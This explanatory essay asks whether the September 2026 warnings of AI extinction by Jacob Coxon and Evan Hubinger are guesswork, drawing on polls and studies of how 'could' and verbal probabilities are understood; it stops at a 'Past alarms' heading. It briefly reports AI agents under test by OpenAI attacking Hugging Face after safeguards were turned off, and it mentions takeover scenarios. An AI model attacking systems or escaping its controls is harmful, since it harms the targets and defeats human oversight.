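# Are warnings about AI risk guesswork? "Could" claims, forecasts, and evidence for events that have not happened

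## The warnings of September 2026 and how the public received them

Warnings about AI risk are public claims that artificial intelligence may cause a catastrophe, at worst human extinction. Many of the people who make them build AI for a living. People often reply that these warnings are guesses, even when they come from engineers, because nothing like this has happened before and no experiment can show that it will.

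The claims are older than the current AI systems, but in September 2026 they reached a larger audience. The science writer Philip Ball points out in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the philosopher Nick Bostrom made the case in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, that Stephen Hawking regularly voiced similar fears, and that Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025.

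### The statements

On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He was 27 and had worked on pretraining for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text. In a thread on X, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, he wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that neither company was acting responsibly. The post had more than 115 million views by the next day, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

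Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (the work of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), replied the same night that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing all humans at ">10% within the next decade" and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence, a system far beyond human ability. He also wrote that the risk from present models is low, but he worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces stronger AI systems. Coxon made the same distinction on CNN, saying that "right now" there is no risk of extinction, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. Both men were warning about systems that do not exist yet, which is a large part of why their warnings are so easily called guesswork.

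Others backed them. LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that Samuel Marks, who leads work on overseeing advanced models at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his part in developing AI and left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about its dangers, appeared on the BBC's *Newsnight* on 9 September. By Ball's account, he called Hubinger's figure "not unreasonable", and the presenter replied, "Wow. Oh my god."

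These statements are of different kinds. Coxon's most quoted line is a possibility claim, a statement that something could, may or might happen, with no probability attached. Elsewhere in the thread he wrote that AI models "will soon be superhuman systems", which is a prediction, an unconditional statement that something will happen.

Hubinger gave a forecast, which is a probability for a defined event by a stated date. His forecast was loose, because "more than 10%" sets a minimum but no maximum, so somebody who believes 11% and somebody who believes 90% could both agree with it. It was still much more informative to the public than "could". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) compared it to Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and reported that people outside the labs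 increasingly hear such figures as a safety alarm and less as a thought experiment. The comparison makes the number seem somewhat better grounded than it is, since aviation engineers have flights and crashes to count. Hubinger's authority for his figure comes from his job, while a superforecaster's comes from being chosen for an unusually accurate record in forecasting tournaments, whatever the subject.

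Neither man said much about how it would happen. A detailed description of one way events could unfold, not necessarily the most likely way, is called a scenario. Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity’s end* lists the familiar ones: AI sets off a nuclear war, AI designs an unstoppable disease, or, in Bostrom's thought experiment, an AI told to make as many paper clips as possible turns the whole Earth into paper clip factories. Coxon wrote later in the month that specific scenarios are "very difficult to convey" and that he needed to work on it.

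The feared event also varies from speaker to speaker. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects, so the term includes outcomes that leave people alive. Anthropic appears to have used the term about its own work. Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) cites press reports of a leaked prospectus for the company's stock market listing, with a warning that its work could pose "existential risks to humanity". Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably predict, steer or stop an AI system. It might lead to extinction or stop well short of it. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher, had long expected AI to advance fairly gradually and people to make it safe. He said that he now saw a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", according to Semafor's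 *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). He added that most people could die, which is horrifying but still a different claim from Hubinger's.

Loss of control and extinction are easy to confuse. When Coxon told the Wall Street Journal that by the end of 2027 things "could be out of control already", the International Business Times wrote that he had shortened his timeline. But he had also changed the event, from extinction to loss of control. Someone can expect loss of control in 2027 and extinction much later or never.

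### The replies

Coxon's famous line claims both that AI could kill everybody by 2030 and that his colleagues believe this. Anyone can check the second claim by asking them, and Hubinger and Marks more or less settled it for at least part of Anthropic by answering in public. Their belief does nothing to establish the first claim.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry, wrote on 9 September in *Two dire warnings, one from Terence Tao* (2026) that Coxon was exaggerating what AI is likely to do soon, but had given a plausible first-hand view of the thinking inside two leading labs. A day later, in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), Marcus rejected outright the prediction of extinction by 2030. He still accepted Coxon as a witness to what people at the labs think, and defended him against smears, but he doubted that people at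 these companies know much about the world beyond their technical field. He argued that even if the machines were superintelligent and wanted to take over, and even setting aside the option of unplugging them, somebody would still have to explain how this would kill every human. Marcus had never seen anyone who predicts extinction do so with sophistication.

That complaint is fair, and Coxon partly concedes it in the remark about scenarios. It is weaker against Hubinger, because a better than 10% chance of extinction by 2036 is compatible with no extinction by 2030 if the danger comes after 2030.

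Talking Points Memo, an American political news site, questioned where estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI come from. It described AI researchers who each have a personal estimate, one under 10% and another over 50%, with no framework for assigning a probability. It compared this to venture capitalists funding ten fantastical business plans in the hope that one succeeds. The same post acknowledged that extinction may be "a very real risk", but argued that it is a poor lens for thinking about AI's dangers. It suggested thinking harder about events people can picture, such as a rogue system that seizes the Pacific Northwest's electrical grid and locks everybody out.

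Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* made the charge of guesswork most bluntly. It called the risk "completely unquantifiable", said the percentages make guesses "seem math-based", and described the predictions as science fiction for now. Michael Vermeer, who studies the security risks of new technologies at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, has a similar view. The Los Angeles Times column quotes him calling extinction forecasts "prophecies" because each depends on untestable assumptions about how events would unfold. In 2025, Vermeer and his colleagues examined three routes to extinction (nuclear weapons, pathogens and deliberate manipulation of the climate). They concluded that all three required human action and faced large obstacles, but they could not rule the threat out. The columnist went further and stated flatly that AI is not poised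 to extinguish humankind. If the assumptions behind the forecasts are untestable, it is hard to see what justifies so much confidence that the forecasts are wrong.

Other critics questioned the source of the warnings. The computer scientist Wendy Hall, who advises the United Nations on AI, told the BBC that she was "shocked" by the posts and that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing" by companies preparing to go public, according to PinkNews' *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* (2026). Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, told Gulf News that the arguments were "sci-fi" and that they help the labs recruit. Ball blamed the industry for setting the terms of the debate and the press for barely asking where the two researchers' claims came from. Coxon told Axios that he left two months before his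 equity vested and had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. Big Technology argued that the marketing theory was implausible because talk of extinction invites pauses and hearings that cost the labs money, although it noted that people can build good careers by speaking out.

People who "don't buy it" may be doubting any of three things. They may doubt the claim, because they think the danger doesn't exist or is much smaller or further off. They may doubt the method, because they think nobody has a way to arrive at 10%. Or they may doubt the speaker, because they think he has something to sell or knows less than he believes. Marcus doubts the claim about 2030 but believes what Coxon says about his colleagues. Talking Points Memo and Big Technology doubt the method, but both allow that the danger may be real. Big Technology also says that the people whose arithmetic it rejects are sincere.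 Hall's remark about marketing concerns only the speaker.

Answering one doubt about the warnings seldom answers another. Coxon's unvested shares are evidence about his motives, but not about what will happen in 2030. Likewise, even if every lab in California were exaggerating to help its stock market listing, that would not change how dangerous superintelligent machines would be.

### The polls

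Big Technology complained that only two opinions were getting attention: that AI has a good chance of killing us all, and that saying so is marketing. At least five polls of American adults in the month after Coxon's thread did not find the public split this way, between people who accept the danger and people who distrust the companies and so dismiss it.

Public First, a London firm, ran the earliest of these polls for Politico. It surveyed 2,064 adults online on 13–15 September, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) gives the results. The risk that advanced AI eventually destroys humanity was "almost certain" to 17%, significant to 20% and moderate to 26%, a total of 63%. Harris voters were more worried than Trump voters, by 70% to 60%, but The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% on both sides answered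 "almost certain". About half of the sample thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing. A pause in development was preferred by 48%, while 31% preferred to carry on.

YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults for CBS on 16–18 September, with a margin of error of 2.5 points. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, even more worried about people using the models to do harm, and few wanted development to stop altogether. Ipsos polled 1,277 adults online for Reuters over four days ending on 20 September. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society. In the same poll, 55% thought a slowdown would be good and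 13% thought it would be bad.

The most useful poll here is Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, because the pollsters asked the same people about the danger and about the companies. 73% were very (38%) or somewhat (35%) concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and 25% were not. 74% had not much trust in the leaders of AI companies or none at all, and "none at all" was the most common answer, at 45%. At least 47% of the sample (73 + 74 − 100) must be in both groups, and if the two answers were unrelated, about 54% would be. So roughly half the country takes the danger seriously and does not trust the people who run the companies.

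The latest poll, by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, is less about extinction but also found public concern about AI. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 64% think AI is developing too fast, 27% think the pace is about right and 8% think it is too slow. About eight in ten say it is extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

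Coxon and Hubinger probably did not create this mood. In Quinnipiac's poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. Reuters and Ipsos found that 39% thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up only three points from August. Suspicion of the companies also predates the resignation. In May, YouGov asked 2,064 adults why AI companies encourage the use of AI, and big majorities picked gaining power and replacing workers, according to CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026). None of these questions mentioned extinction, so the September news may have changed opinion about extinction without changing these other views.

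The polls don't support Hubinger's number either, because answers like "concerned" are not probabilities. Someone who puts the risk at one in a hundred can reasonably be very concerned about it, and "moderate risk" might mean 5% to one respondent and 40% to another. The 17% who chose "almost certain" went far beyond anything Hubinger or Hinton had said. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* pointed out, about the Politico poll, that majority opinion is a poor guide to reality on a question like this. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents, so the more common fear is closer to Vermeer's than to Coxon's. All of these samples are American, and opinion elsewhere may differ.

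Half of Politico's sample thought the AI leaders were sincere, while three-quarters of Quinnipiac's did not trust them. The samples and questions differed, but the two results are compatible. Someone who believes a company head's warning that his product might kill everyone has good reason not to trust him if he keeps building it.

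## What "could" asserts and what readers hear

In the most widely read AI warning of September 2026, Coxon wrote that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Hubinger backed him, writing that people at Anthropic "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", as Axios reported. Slightly simplified, the claim is that AI could kill everyone by 2030. Whether that is true depends on what "could" means, and the word has at least four meanings.

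### Four meanings of "could"

The weakest meaning of "could" is that an event is logically possible. AI could kill everyone by 2030 in this sense, because the scenario involves no contradiction. The same is true of absurd scenarios, such as pigeons killing everyone, so logical possibility alone gives nobody a reason to worry.

Physical possibility is a stronger condition. An event is physically possible if the laws of nature permit it, and a stricter version also requires a route to it from the world as it is now, in the time available. A sufficiently bad disease could kill everyone without breaking any law of physics, so the lenient version is easily met. The strict version is much harder to meet, because 2030 is close and the machines would need laboratories, factories or human helpers that already exist or could be in place by then. Marcus was asking about the strict version when he asked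 how a hostile superintelligence would actually kill every human, and Vermeer's team at RAND investigated it by examining three routes to extinction and the obstacles on each. Whether a route exists doesn't depend on who is speaking, so if there is none, Coxon is wrong in this sense, however sincere he is.

"Could" may also mean only that nothing the speaker knows rules out the event, which philosophers call epistemic possibility. A claim of this kind can be true purely because the speaker is ignorant. A man who has lost his keys can truthfully say that they could be in the car, even if they are in his coat. His wife, who can see them in the coat, cannot truthfully say so. In the same way, somebody who has never read anything about AI can truthfully say that it could kill everyone by 2030, because he knows nothing that rules it out.

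The charge of guesswork is strongest here, but it would be a mistake to dismiss every claim that something "could" happen. If a bomb disposal officer has examined a suitcase and says it could explode, she is also only reporting that she can't rule that out, but people have good reason to leave the building. The same words from a passer-by tell them much less. How much the warning tells people depends on how much the speaker knows and how hard she has tried to rule out the danger. Coxon and Hubinger know far more than most people about how companies build AI models, but unlike the officer, who has seen other bombs, they have never examined a superintelligence.

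Finally, "could" may mean that something is likely enough to plan for. When a neighbour says the river could flood tonight, she means you should move your car. The probability required depends on the stakes. Few people carry an umbrella for a 2% chance of rain, but no airline would fly a plane with a 2% chance of crashing. So two people can agree on the probability of extinction and still disagree about whether it "could" happen in this sense, if one thinks precautions would do little harm and the other thinks they would be disastrous. Coxon presumably meant "could" in at least this sense, since he resigned over the risk.

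People often call a danger worth planning for a "serious possibility", but the philosopher Isaac Levi used the phrase more strictly. In *The Enterprise of Knowledge* (1980), he counted as seriously possible anything consistent with what a person takes for granted. On his account, a person who can't rule out extinction has to consider it when she decides what to do, but that doesn't settle how probable it is or how much weight it deserves.

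Showing that extinction from AI can't be excluded establishes only that we don't know enough to dismiss it, yet people often go straight from there to demanding a plan for it. Sceptics make the reverse mistake when they conclude that extinction can be ignored because nobody has described a convincing route to it. The lack of a description is some evidence that there is no route, but how much depends on how hard competent people have looked for one.

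### Why a bare "could" says so little

Suppose the probability of AI killing everyone by 2030 is *p*. "It could happen" means only that *p* is greater than 0, and "it could fail to happen" means only that *p* is less than 1. Both sentences are true for every value in between, whether one in a billion or 99%, so they are true of almost any event people would bother to argue about.

Later events don't refute either sentence. If people are still alive in 2031, Coxon can correctly point out that he only said AI could kill them. Someone who said that it could all turn out fine would also have been right, even if everyone had died by then. This is partly why critics call such warnings untestable.

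A second Axios piece, *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), shows how much information the word can lose. It opens with researchers acknowledging a "non-zero chance" that AI kills off humanity within a decade. Hubinger had said more than 10%, which is a far stronger claim. The article also lists other people's estimates of "p(doom)", insiders' shorthand for the probability of an AI catastrophe. The safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99.99%. Yann LeCun, who founded AMI Labs, considers any such figure a wild guess but thinks doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". The two estimates may not concern the same event, since some people count the collapse of civilisation or loss of control as doom. Still, both men could presumably sign a statement that the chance is not zero, so the public learns little from it about the danger.

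A bare "could" is sometimes very informative. Parents who hear that their four-year-old could open the gun cabinet learn something important, even without a probability, because they had assumed that she couldn't. Similarly, some readers of Coxon's thread may never have considered extinction by AI until they learned from it that somebody who builds these systems does.

Listeners also know that people don't usually mention things merely because they are possible. If a mechanic says the brakes could fail, the driver assumes the mechanic has seen something wrong with them. Listeners can reasonably conclude that an event is more likely when someone says it could happen, but the speaker has no control over how much more likely they think it is.

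### What people hear

Teigen and Filkuková (2013), in *Can > Will*, showed people how a product feature varied and asked them to write natural sentences about it with "will" or "can". If laptop batteries lasted between 1.5 and 3.5 hours, people wrote that a battery *will* last 1.5 or 2.5 hours but that it *can* last 3.5. In four experiments, people consistently used "can" for the highest values, for bad outcomes as well as good ones. A fifth experiment found that people who read such sentences take even "can" to describe something probable, although speakers use it for rare outcomes at the edge of the range.

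Juanchich, Teigen and Gourdon (2013), in *Top scores are possible, bottom scores are certain*, found much the same with "possible". They gave 50 online participants bar charts of battery life, weight lost on a diet and how far jeans shrink in the wash. In each chart, the middle value was the most common. The participants then completed sentences such as "It is possible that the battery will last … hours", and between 73% and 77% chose the maximum. When the sentence used "certain" instead, between 76% and 80% chose the minimum. Participants could also add a modifier, and with "possible" they mostly added "up to".

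In experiments of this sort, the maximum typically occurs 5–10% of the time. But when the same researchers asked 43 Norwegian psychology students what probability a speaker has in mind when he says it is possible the battery will last three hours, the average answer was 52.6%. Earlier studies had put "possible" at 40–50%. The students also disagreed considerably, with a standard deviation of about 18 points.

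The same person can call an unlikely outcome "possible" and then overestimate how likely it is, so careless listeners don't seem to be the explanation for the misunderstanding. *People prefer to predict middle, most likely quantitative outcomes* (Juanchich, Sirota and Teigen, 2023) describes an earlier climate experiment in which participants looked at a range of projections and picked a sea-level rise of 45 cm as "possible", although it had a frequency of 10% in the data in front of them. When asked afterwards how likely that rise was, the same participants said 50%.

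The "up to" reading fits AI warnings quite well. Somebody who says that AI could kill us all may be describing the top of a range of harms, the way a shop advertises up to 70% off. Shoppers know from experience not to expect 70% off every item. A reader of Coxon's thread has neither a bar chart nor similar experience with AI warnings.

People describe extreme outcomes in response to particular words, such as "possible" and "can", not from a general taste for extremes. In the 2023 paper, Juanchich and colleagues let 114 British residents choose their own probability words and numbers, and only 15% of the resulting sentences described an extreme outcome. Most people wrote about the middle of the range, although they still overestimated how likely it was. In later experiments in the same series, participants judged predictions of middle outcomes more useful and predictions of extreme outcomes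 more interesting, which may partly explain why Coxon's post drew so many views.

Listeners adjust for how common an event seems, so we also can't conclude that his readers took "could" to mean 50%. Laptop batteries often last three hours, but extinction by AI has never happened, and people who hear that a meteorite could hit their house don't prepare to leave. The experiments make it likely that some readers inferred a much larger probability than they would have from a number, but nobody seems to have measured how large.

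### Attempts to fix the vocabulary

Experts do no better than students. Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's Office of National Estimates for many years, gave an example in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). In 1951 his group wrote that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year should be considered a "serious possibility". When a State Department official later asked what that meant, Kent said he personally had in mind odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, because he and his colleagues had understood the odds to be much lower. Kent then asked the other analysts who had agreed on the wording, and their odds ranged from 20 to 80 up to 80 to 20, so they had approved the same sentence while disagreeing about whether an attack was likely.

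Kent's remedy was a fixed list of phrases, each with a numerical range. He wanted to keep plain "possible" for cases in which analysts couldn't estimate the odds. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, later adopted a similar list. In its reports, "very likely" means a probability above 90%, "likely" above 66%, "unlikely" below 33% and "very unlikely" below 10%. The reports also use "could", which is not on the list.

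*Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) tested whether readers understand the panel's probability words as intended. Participants read sentences from the reports and estimated the probabilities behind them. Their estimates were closer to 50% than the panel intended, with "very likely" well under 90% and "very unlikely" well over 10%, even when they could consult the panel's conversion table. A larger 2014 study by David Budescu and colleagues, with samples from 24 countries, found the same pattern across languages. Readers did better when every sentence gave the numerical range next to the word.

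For a warning about extinction, the gap between what a writer means and what readers understand matters most when the probability is low. An analyst who writes "very unlikely" to mean 1% can expect some readers to take it as 15% or 20%. Adding a numerical range helps, but Dhami and Mandel point out in *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers* that attaching numbers to words doesn't remove their imprecision. "Unlikely (below 33%)" covers both a 0.1% and a 30% chance of extinction, which hardly anybody would respond to in the same way.

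The wording of a probability also affects whether readers think about why an event might happen or why it might not. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, by Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, reports eight experiments with 4,150 participants, comparing the IPCC's "unlikely" with phrases like "a small possibility". In one experiment, 481 British residents took "unlikely" to mean a slightly higher probability (about 24% on average) than "a small possibility" (about 19%). Yet when participants had to pick a reason to go with the statement, 97% of those who read "unlikely" picked a reason why the event would not happen, compared with 20% of those who read "a small possibility". Participants were also more likely to think a scientist was disagreeing with his colleagues if he said "unlikely" (48%) than if he used the other phrase (22%).

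This probably causes some needless arguments about AI. A sceptic who says extinction is unlikely and a worried engineer who says it is a small possibility may have the same probability in mind, such as 5%, but an audience would hear a dispute. The wording may affect fear less, though. In another of the experiments, with 802 participants, it changed how much agreement people perceived among scientists, but not how concerned they felt.

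### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

A speaker who knows all this might still prefer "could" because they consider it honest. But many scientists and officials worry that admitting any uncertainty will make people trust them less.

van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, 1,122 participants read a short text about unemployment, the number of tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. Some of them saw only a figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people in the United Kingdom. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third group read instead that there was some uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

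The vague verbal hedge lowered trust. On a seven-point scale, trust in the number averaged 4.52 with the number alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the hedge. The difference between the first two is small enough to be chance. Trust in the people who wrote the report averaged 4.55 with the number alone, 4.58 with the range and 4.19 with the hedge.

Across the four online experiments, van der Bles and colleagues estimated that verbal uncertainty lowered trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations and trust in its source by 0.21. Numerical ranges lowered them by 0.15 and 0.03. In the fifth experiment, 1,531 readers of the live BBC News website saw one of three versions of a story about unemployment. Neither a range nor the word "estimated" affected their trust. But "estimated" is a mild hedge that readers hardly noticed in the online experiments either, so the BBC result doesn't show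 that a vaguer hedge would be harmless.

All of this concerned present facts that somebody had measured, whereas a warning about 2030 concerns the future. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, the follow-up by van der Bles and Schneider, comes somewhat closer to that case. In a survey of 10,519 people, in 12 countries according to the Royal Society's *Numbers speak louder than words when communicating uncertainty in statistics*, giving a range around COVID-19 statistics slightly lowered trust in the number and did not affect trust in the source. A second study of 2,309 people found a similarly small effect for projections of future COVID-19 figures. Stating only that uncertainty existed could reduce trust in both the number and the source.

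Newer work suggests that any loss of trust from communicating uncertainty is small or hard to detect. Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, pooled 28 studies, 23 of which had null results, and found no overall effect on trust in the source. They also criticised the field because most of the experiments used invented situations with no real person or organisation to trust. Some studies do find an effect, but not always in the same direction. In the trials behind *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty*, adding a margin of error to a plain-language summary of a health study made Norwegian readers trust the information less, while the drop among American readers was smaller and not statistically significant.

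Part of the explanation may be that people respond differently to different kinds of uncertainty. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) found that admitting gaps in knowledge slightly raised credibility, by 0.09 standard deviations, whereas reporting that scientists disagree had a small negative effect (0.12). AI researchers disagree widely in public, with estimates of the probability of doom ranging from negligible to 99.99%. If these results carry over to AI risk, that disagreement hurts the researchers' credibility more than admitting gaps in their knowledge does.

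Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, found that the better evidence fits people's existing beliefs, the more a mention of uncertainty reduces their trust in it and in its source. Hedging a warning might therefore make it seem evasive to somebody who already fears AI, but easier to accept for somebody who doesn't. This may be a reason to hedge when addressing sceptics, though van der Bles and colleagues found no such dependence on prior attitudes in their earlier experiments on migration figures.

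These studies probably understate the problem with a bare "could", because in nearly all of them the reader gets an estimate and then some doubt about it. "AI could kill everyone by 2030" has no estimate, like the vague sentence about unemployment with the figure removed. It is not unreasonable to see this as a dodge, since a speaker who never gives a number can't be shown to have got it wrong.

Giving a probability as a number has drawbacks too. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) found that forecasters who gave a low probability and turned out wrong kept more credibility if they had used a number. If they turned out right, words served them better. For high probabilities, the format made no difference. Words also conveyed an implied recommendation more clearly, while numbers conveyed the probability more clearly. This is a problem for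 somebody like Coxon, who wants people both to understand the risk and to act on it. A number can also be vaguer than it looks. Axios notes that inside a lab "10%" may be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, which is close to what "could" means.

No published experiment seems to have given people the same AI warning with and without a hedge and measured their trust. Existing message tests measured other things. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that talk of extinction has failed to mobilise the public, and that concern rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. Several of the researchers work for organisations that want to mobilise the public, so they have a practical interest in which messages work, but no obvious interest in finding that extinction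 messages work less well.

Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) found that participants needed a real example of harm before catastrophic risks seemed plausible to them. The consultancy had expected to start with people's current worries about AI and build up to catastrophe. The example it used was the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by AI agents that OpenAI was testing. Even then, participants brought up *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, though the script's own mention of science fiction may have prompted them. An example like this gives listeners some reason to think that a speaker who says "could" is relying on more than a failure to rule something out.

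Coxon's sentence can therefore mislead in two opposite ways. One reader takes it as a forecast, perhaps at roughly even odds, and is frightened by a probability Coxon never stated. Another notices that he gave no probability, dismisses the sentence as evasive, and misses whatever he knows that might have deserved attention. Both need to know how likely he thinks the event is, and by when, which repeating "could" more earnestly won't tell them.

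## Distrust of the people who warn

Some people don't trust anybody in Coxon's line of work, so they never ask how likely he thinks extinction is. In Politico's poll, about a quarter of Americans saw AI leaders' warnings of extinction as marketing. Other people distrust the warnings because prophets have often predicted the end of the world and been wrong.

### The argument from motive

Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, makes a mild version of the first complaint. He writes that alarmism "might even become a kind of salesmanship", because a technology that can wipe out civilisation must be very powerful. Guerrero-Saade's version, in Gulf News, is that talk of doom helps the labs "recruit certain types of folks".

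The harshest version is *The AI Doomers’ Playbook*, which Nirit Weiss-Blatt published in Techdirt after campaigners called in 2023 for a six-month pause in AI development. She accuses Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, of "AI Panic Marketing". She also quotes the journalist Brian Merchant, who argued that OpenAI need not worry about scaring off customers when "what you're selling is the fearsome power that your service promises".

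The argument is that AI companies gain when people believe their products are powerful, and that saying a product could kill everyone makes it seem powerful. The companies therefore have a reason to say it whether or not it is true. The conclusion is that the warnings are advertising and can be ignored.

The premise about gain is hard to deny, since these companies raise enormous sums on expectations of what AI will do. The premise about seeming powerful is weaker. A bank that buys an AI system wants it to be powerful but also to do what it is told, and a warning of extinction casts doubt on whether it will. Big Technology also points out that talk of extinction invites costly pauses and hearings.

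TechCentral.ie suggests a different reason why Altman, Elon Musk and Anthropic's Dario Amodei have called for a slowdown. It says the companies have spent vast sums on data centres with little profit in sight, so a slowdown would suit them, and regulation would keep new competitors out. That may be right, but if critics can attribute warnings either to a company's strength or to its troubles, they can find a commercial explanation for almost any warning.

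The same is true of reassurance. Weiss-Blatt quotes two Meta employees who argue against the alarm, including LeCun, then the company's chief AI scientist, but doesn't ask what Meta stood to gain if people stayed calm.

Even if people who warn about AI risk profit from their warnings, it doesn't follow that the warnings are false. A plumber who says that your boiler is leaking will earn money from mending it, but the boiler may still be leaking.

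Most of these critics don't draw that conclusion. Ball doesn't think the claims are purely cynical marketing, and he believes that Coxon and Hubinger spoke in good faith. TechCentral.ie gives Coxon the benefit of the doubt and accepts that some lab might have a truly dangerous system. Weiss-Blatt comes closest to dismissing the warnings because of who gives them, but she also complains that the people who warn offer no evidence. This is a better objection because it doesn't depend on their motives.

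### An executive, a resigner and an academic

How much we should trust a warning from someone with a motive to give it depends on how much more likely he is to give it if it is true than if it is false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chief executive would warn of extinction with 90% probability if the danger were real and with 60% probability if it were not. A listener who put the danger at 10% beforehand should raise her estimate to about 14%. If he were equally likely to warn either way, she should stay at 10%. She should go below 10% only if he is *more* likely to warn when there is no danger, which hardly anybody claims. So a speaker's motive can be a reason to ignore his warning, but not a reason to think the danger is less likely than we thought before hearing it.

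Altman has a great deal to gain from OpenAI's success, so listeners should discount what he says about its importance. But Techdirt, mocking him, recounts that in 2016 he said he kept guns, gold and gas masks and had land in Big Sur he could fly to in a catastrophe. An attack by AI was among the possibilities he discussed with friends. OpenAI was then a young non-profit laboratory with very little to sell. The story is some evidence that he was afraid before he had a product to advertise, but it is not evidence that his fear was justified.

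Coxon is a better witness because he gave up his unvested shares when he resigned after only four months at Anthropic. Axios notes that other researchers have resigned over safety, but only after years of work, when their shares had presumably vested.

He isn't entirely disinterested, because he still has equity in OpenAI. If alarm really is good advertising for the whole industry, he gains from it. But in the same thread he accused OpenAI of acting irresponsibly and raised the possibility of a temporary ban on improving AI models, which seems unlikely to increase the value of his shares. He may also have benefited from becoming famous.

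Coxon also answered the charge that such warnings are marketing. According to NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'*, he wrote that executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible", and that he hears the same people express fear in private. If so, the companies' public statements understate what their leaders believe, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the warnings were marketing. Outsiders have only his word for the private conversations, but his former colleagues can contradict him if he made them up.

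Guerrero-Saade's remark about recruitment is a more serious problem for Coxon than any suspicion about his shares. If talk of doom attracts people who already believe in it, a lab will fill up with sincere believers whether or not AI is dangerous, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Ball has a related worry that the industry has promoted the myth of its own genius so well that its leaders "now seem to believe this myth themselves". Forfeiting equity doesn't answer either objection, because neither accuses anyone of lying.

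Among the people who spoke up in September, Hinton, an academic who has left Google, comes closest to having no financial stake, though he may still own shares in the company. Ball questions his competence rather than his financial motives. He objects that Hinton makes claims about AI and consciousness that exasperate cognitive scientists, so a Nobel prize for work on AI doesn't make him a reliable guide to everything AI might do. A critic who can't point to a financial motive has to argue about competence, and then about the claim itself.

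A professor can have other interests. Weiss-Blatt says panic is some campaigners' product and source of income, and an academic whose grants come from people worried about extinction would be in a similar position. Academics without shares in AI companies also disagree with each other. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist whom Ball quotes, attributes the Hugging Face attack to poor security at OpenAI rather than to an out-of-control AI.

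Some of this dispute can be judged without trusting anyone. When CNN asked Coxon how AI could lead to extinction, he pointed to the Hugging Face attack. Ball objected that he could have made up that story himself without any inside knowledge. But outsiders can examine an argument that needs no inside knowledge, as Mitchell did. She pointed out that OpenAI had turned off safeguards and accidentally left the model a route to the internet. Whether she or Coxon draws the better lesson from the attack doesn't depend on anyone's shareholdings.

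Ball says Hubinger's figure of more than 10% seems "plucked out of thin air", and Hubinger's posts don't show how he reached it. Unless he explains his reasoning, the public can only take the number on trust, which makes it fair to ask about his employer.

### Past alarms

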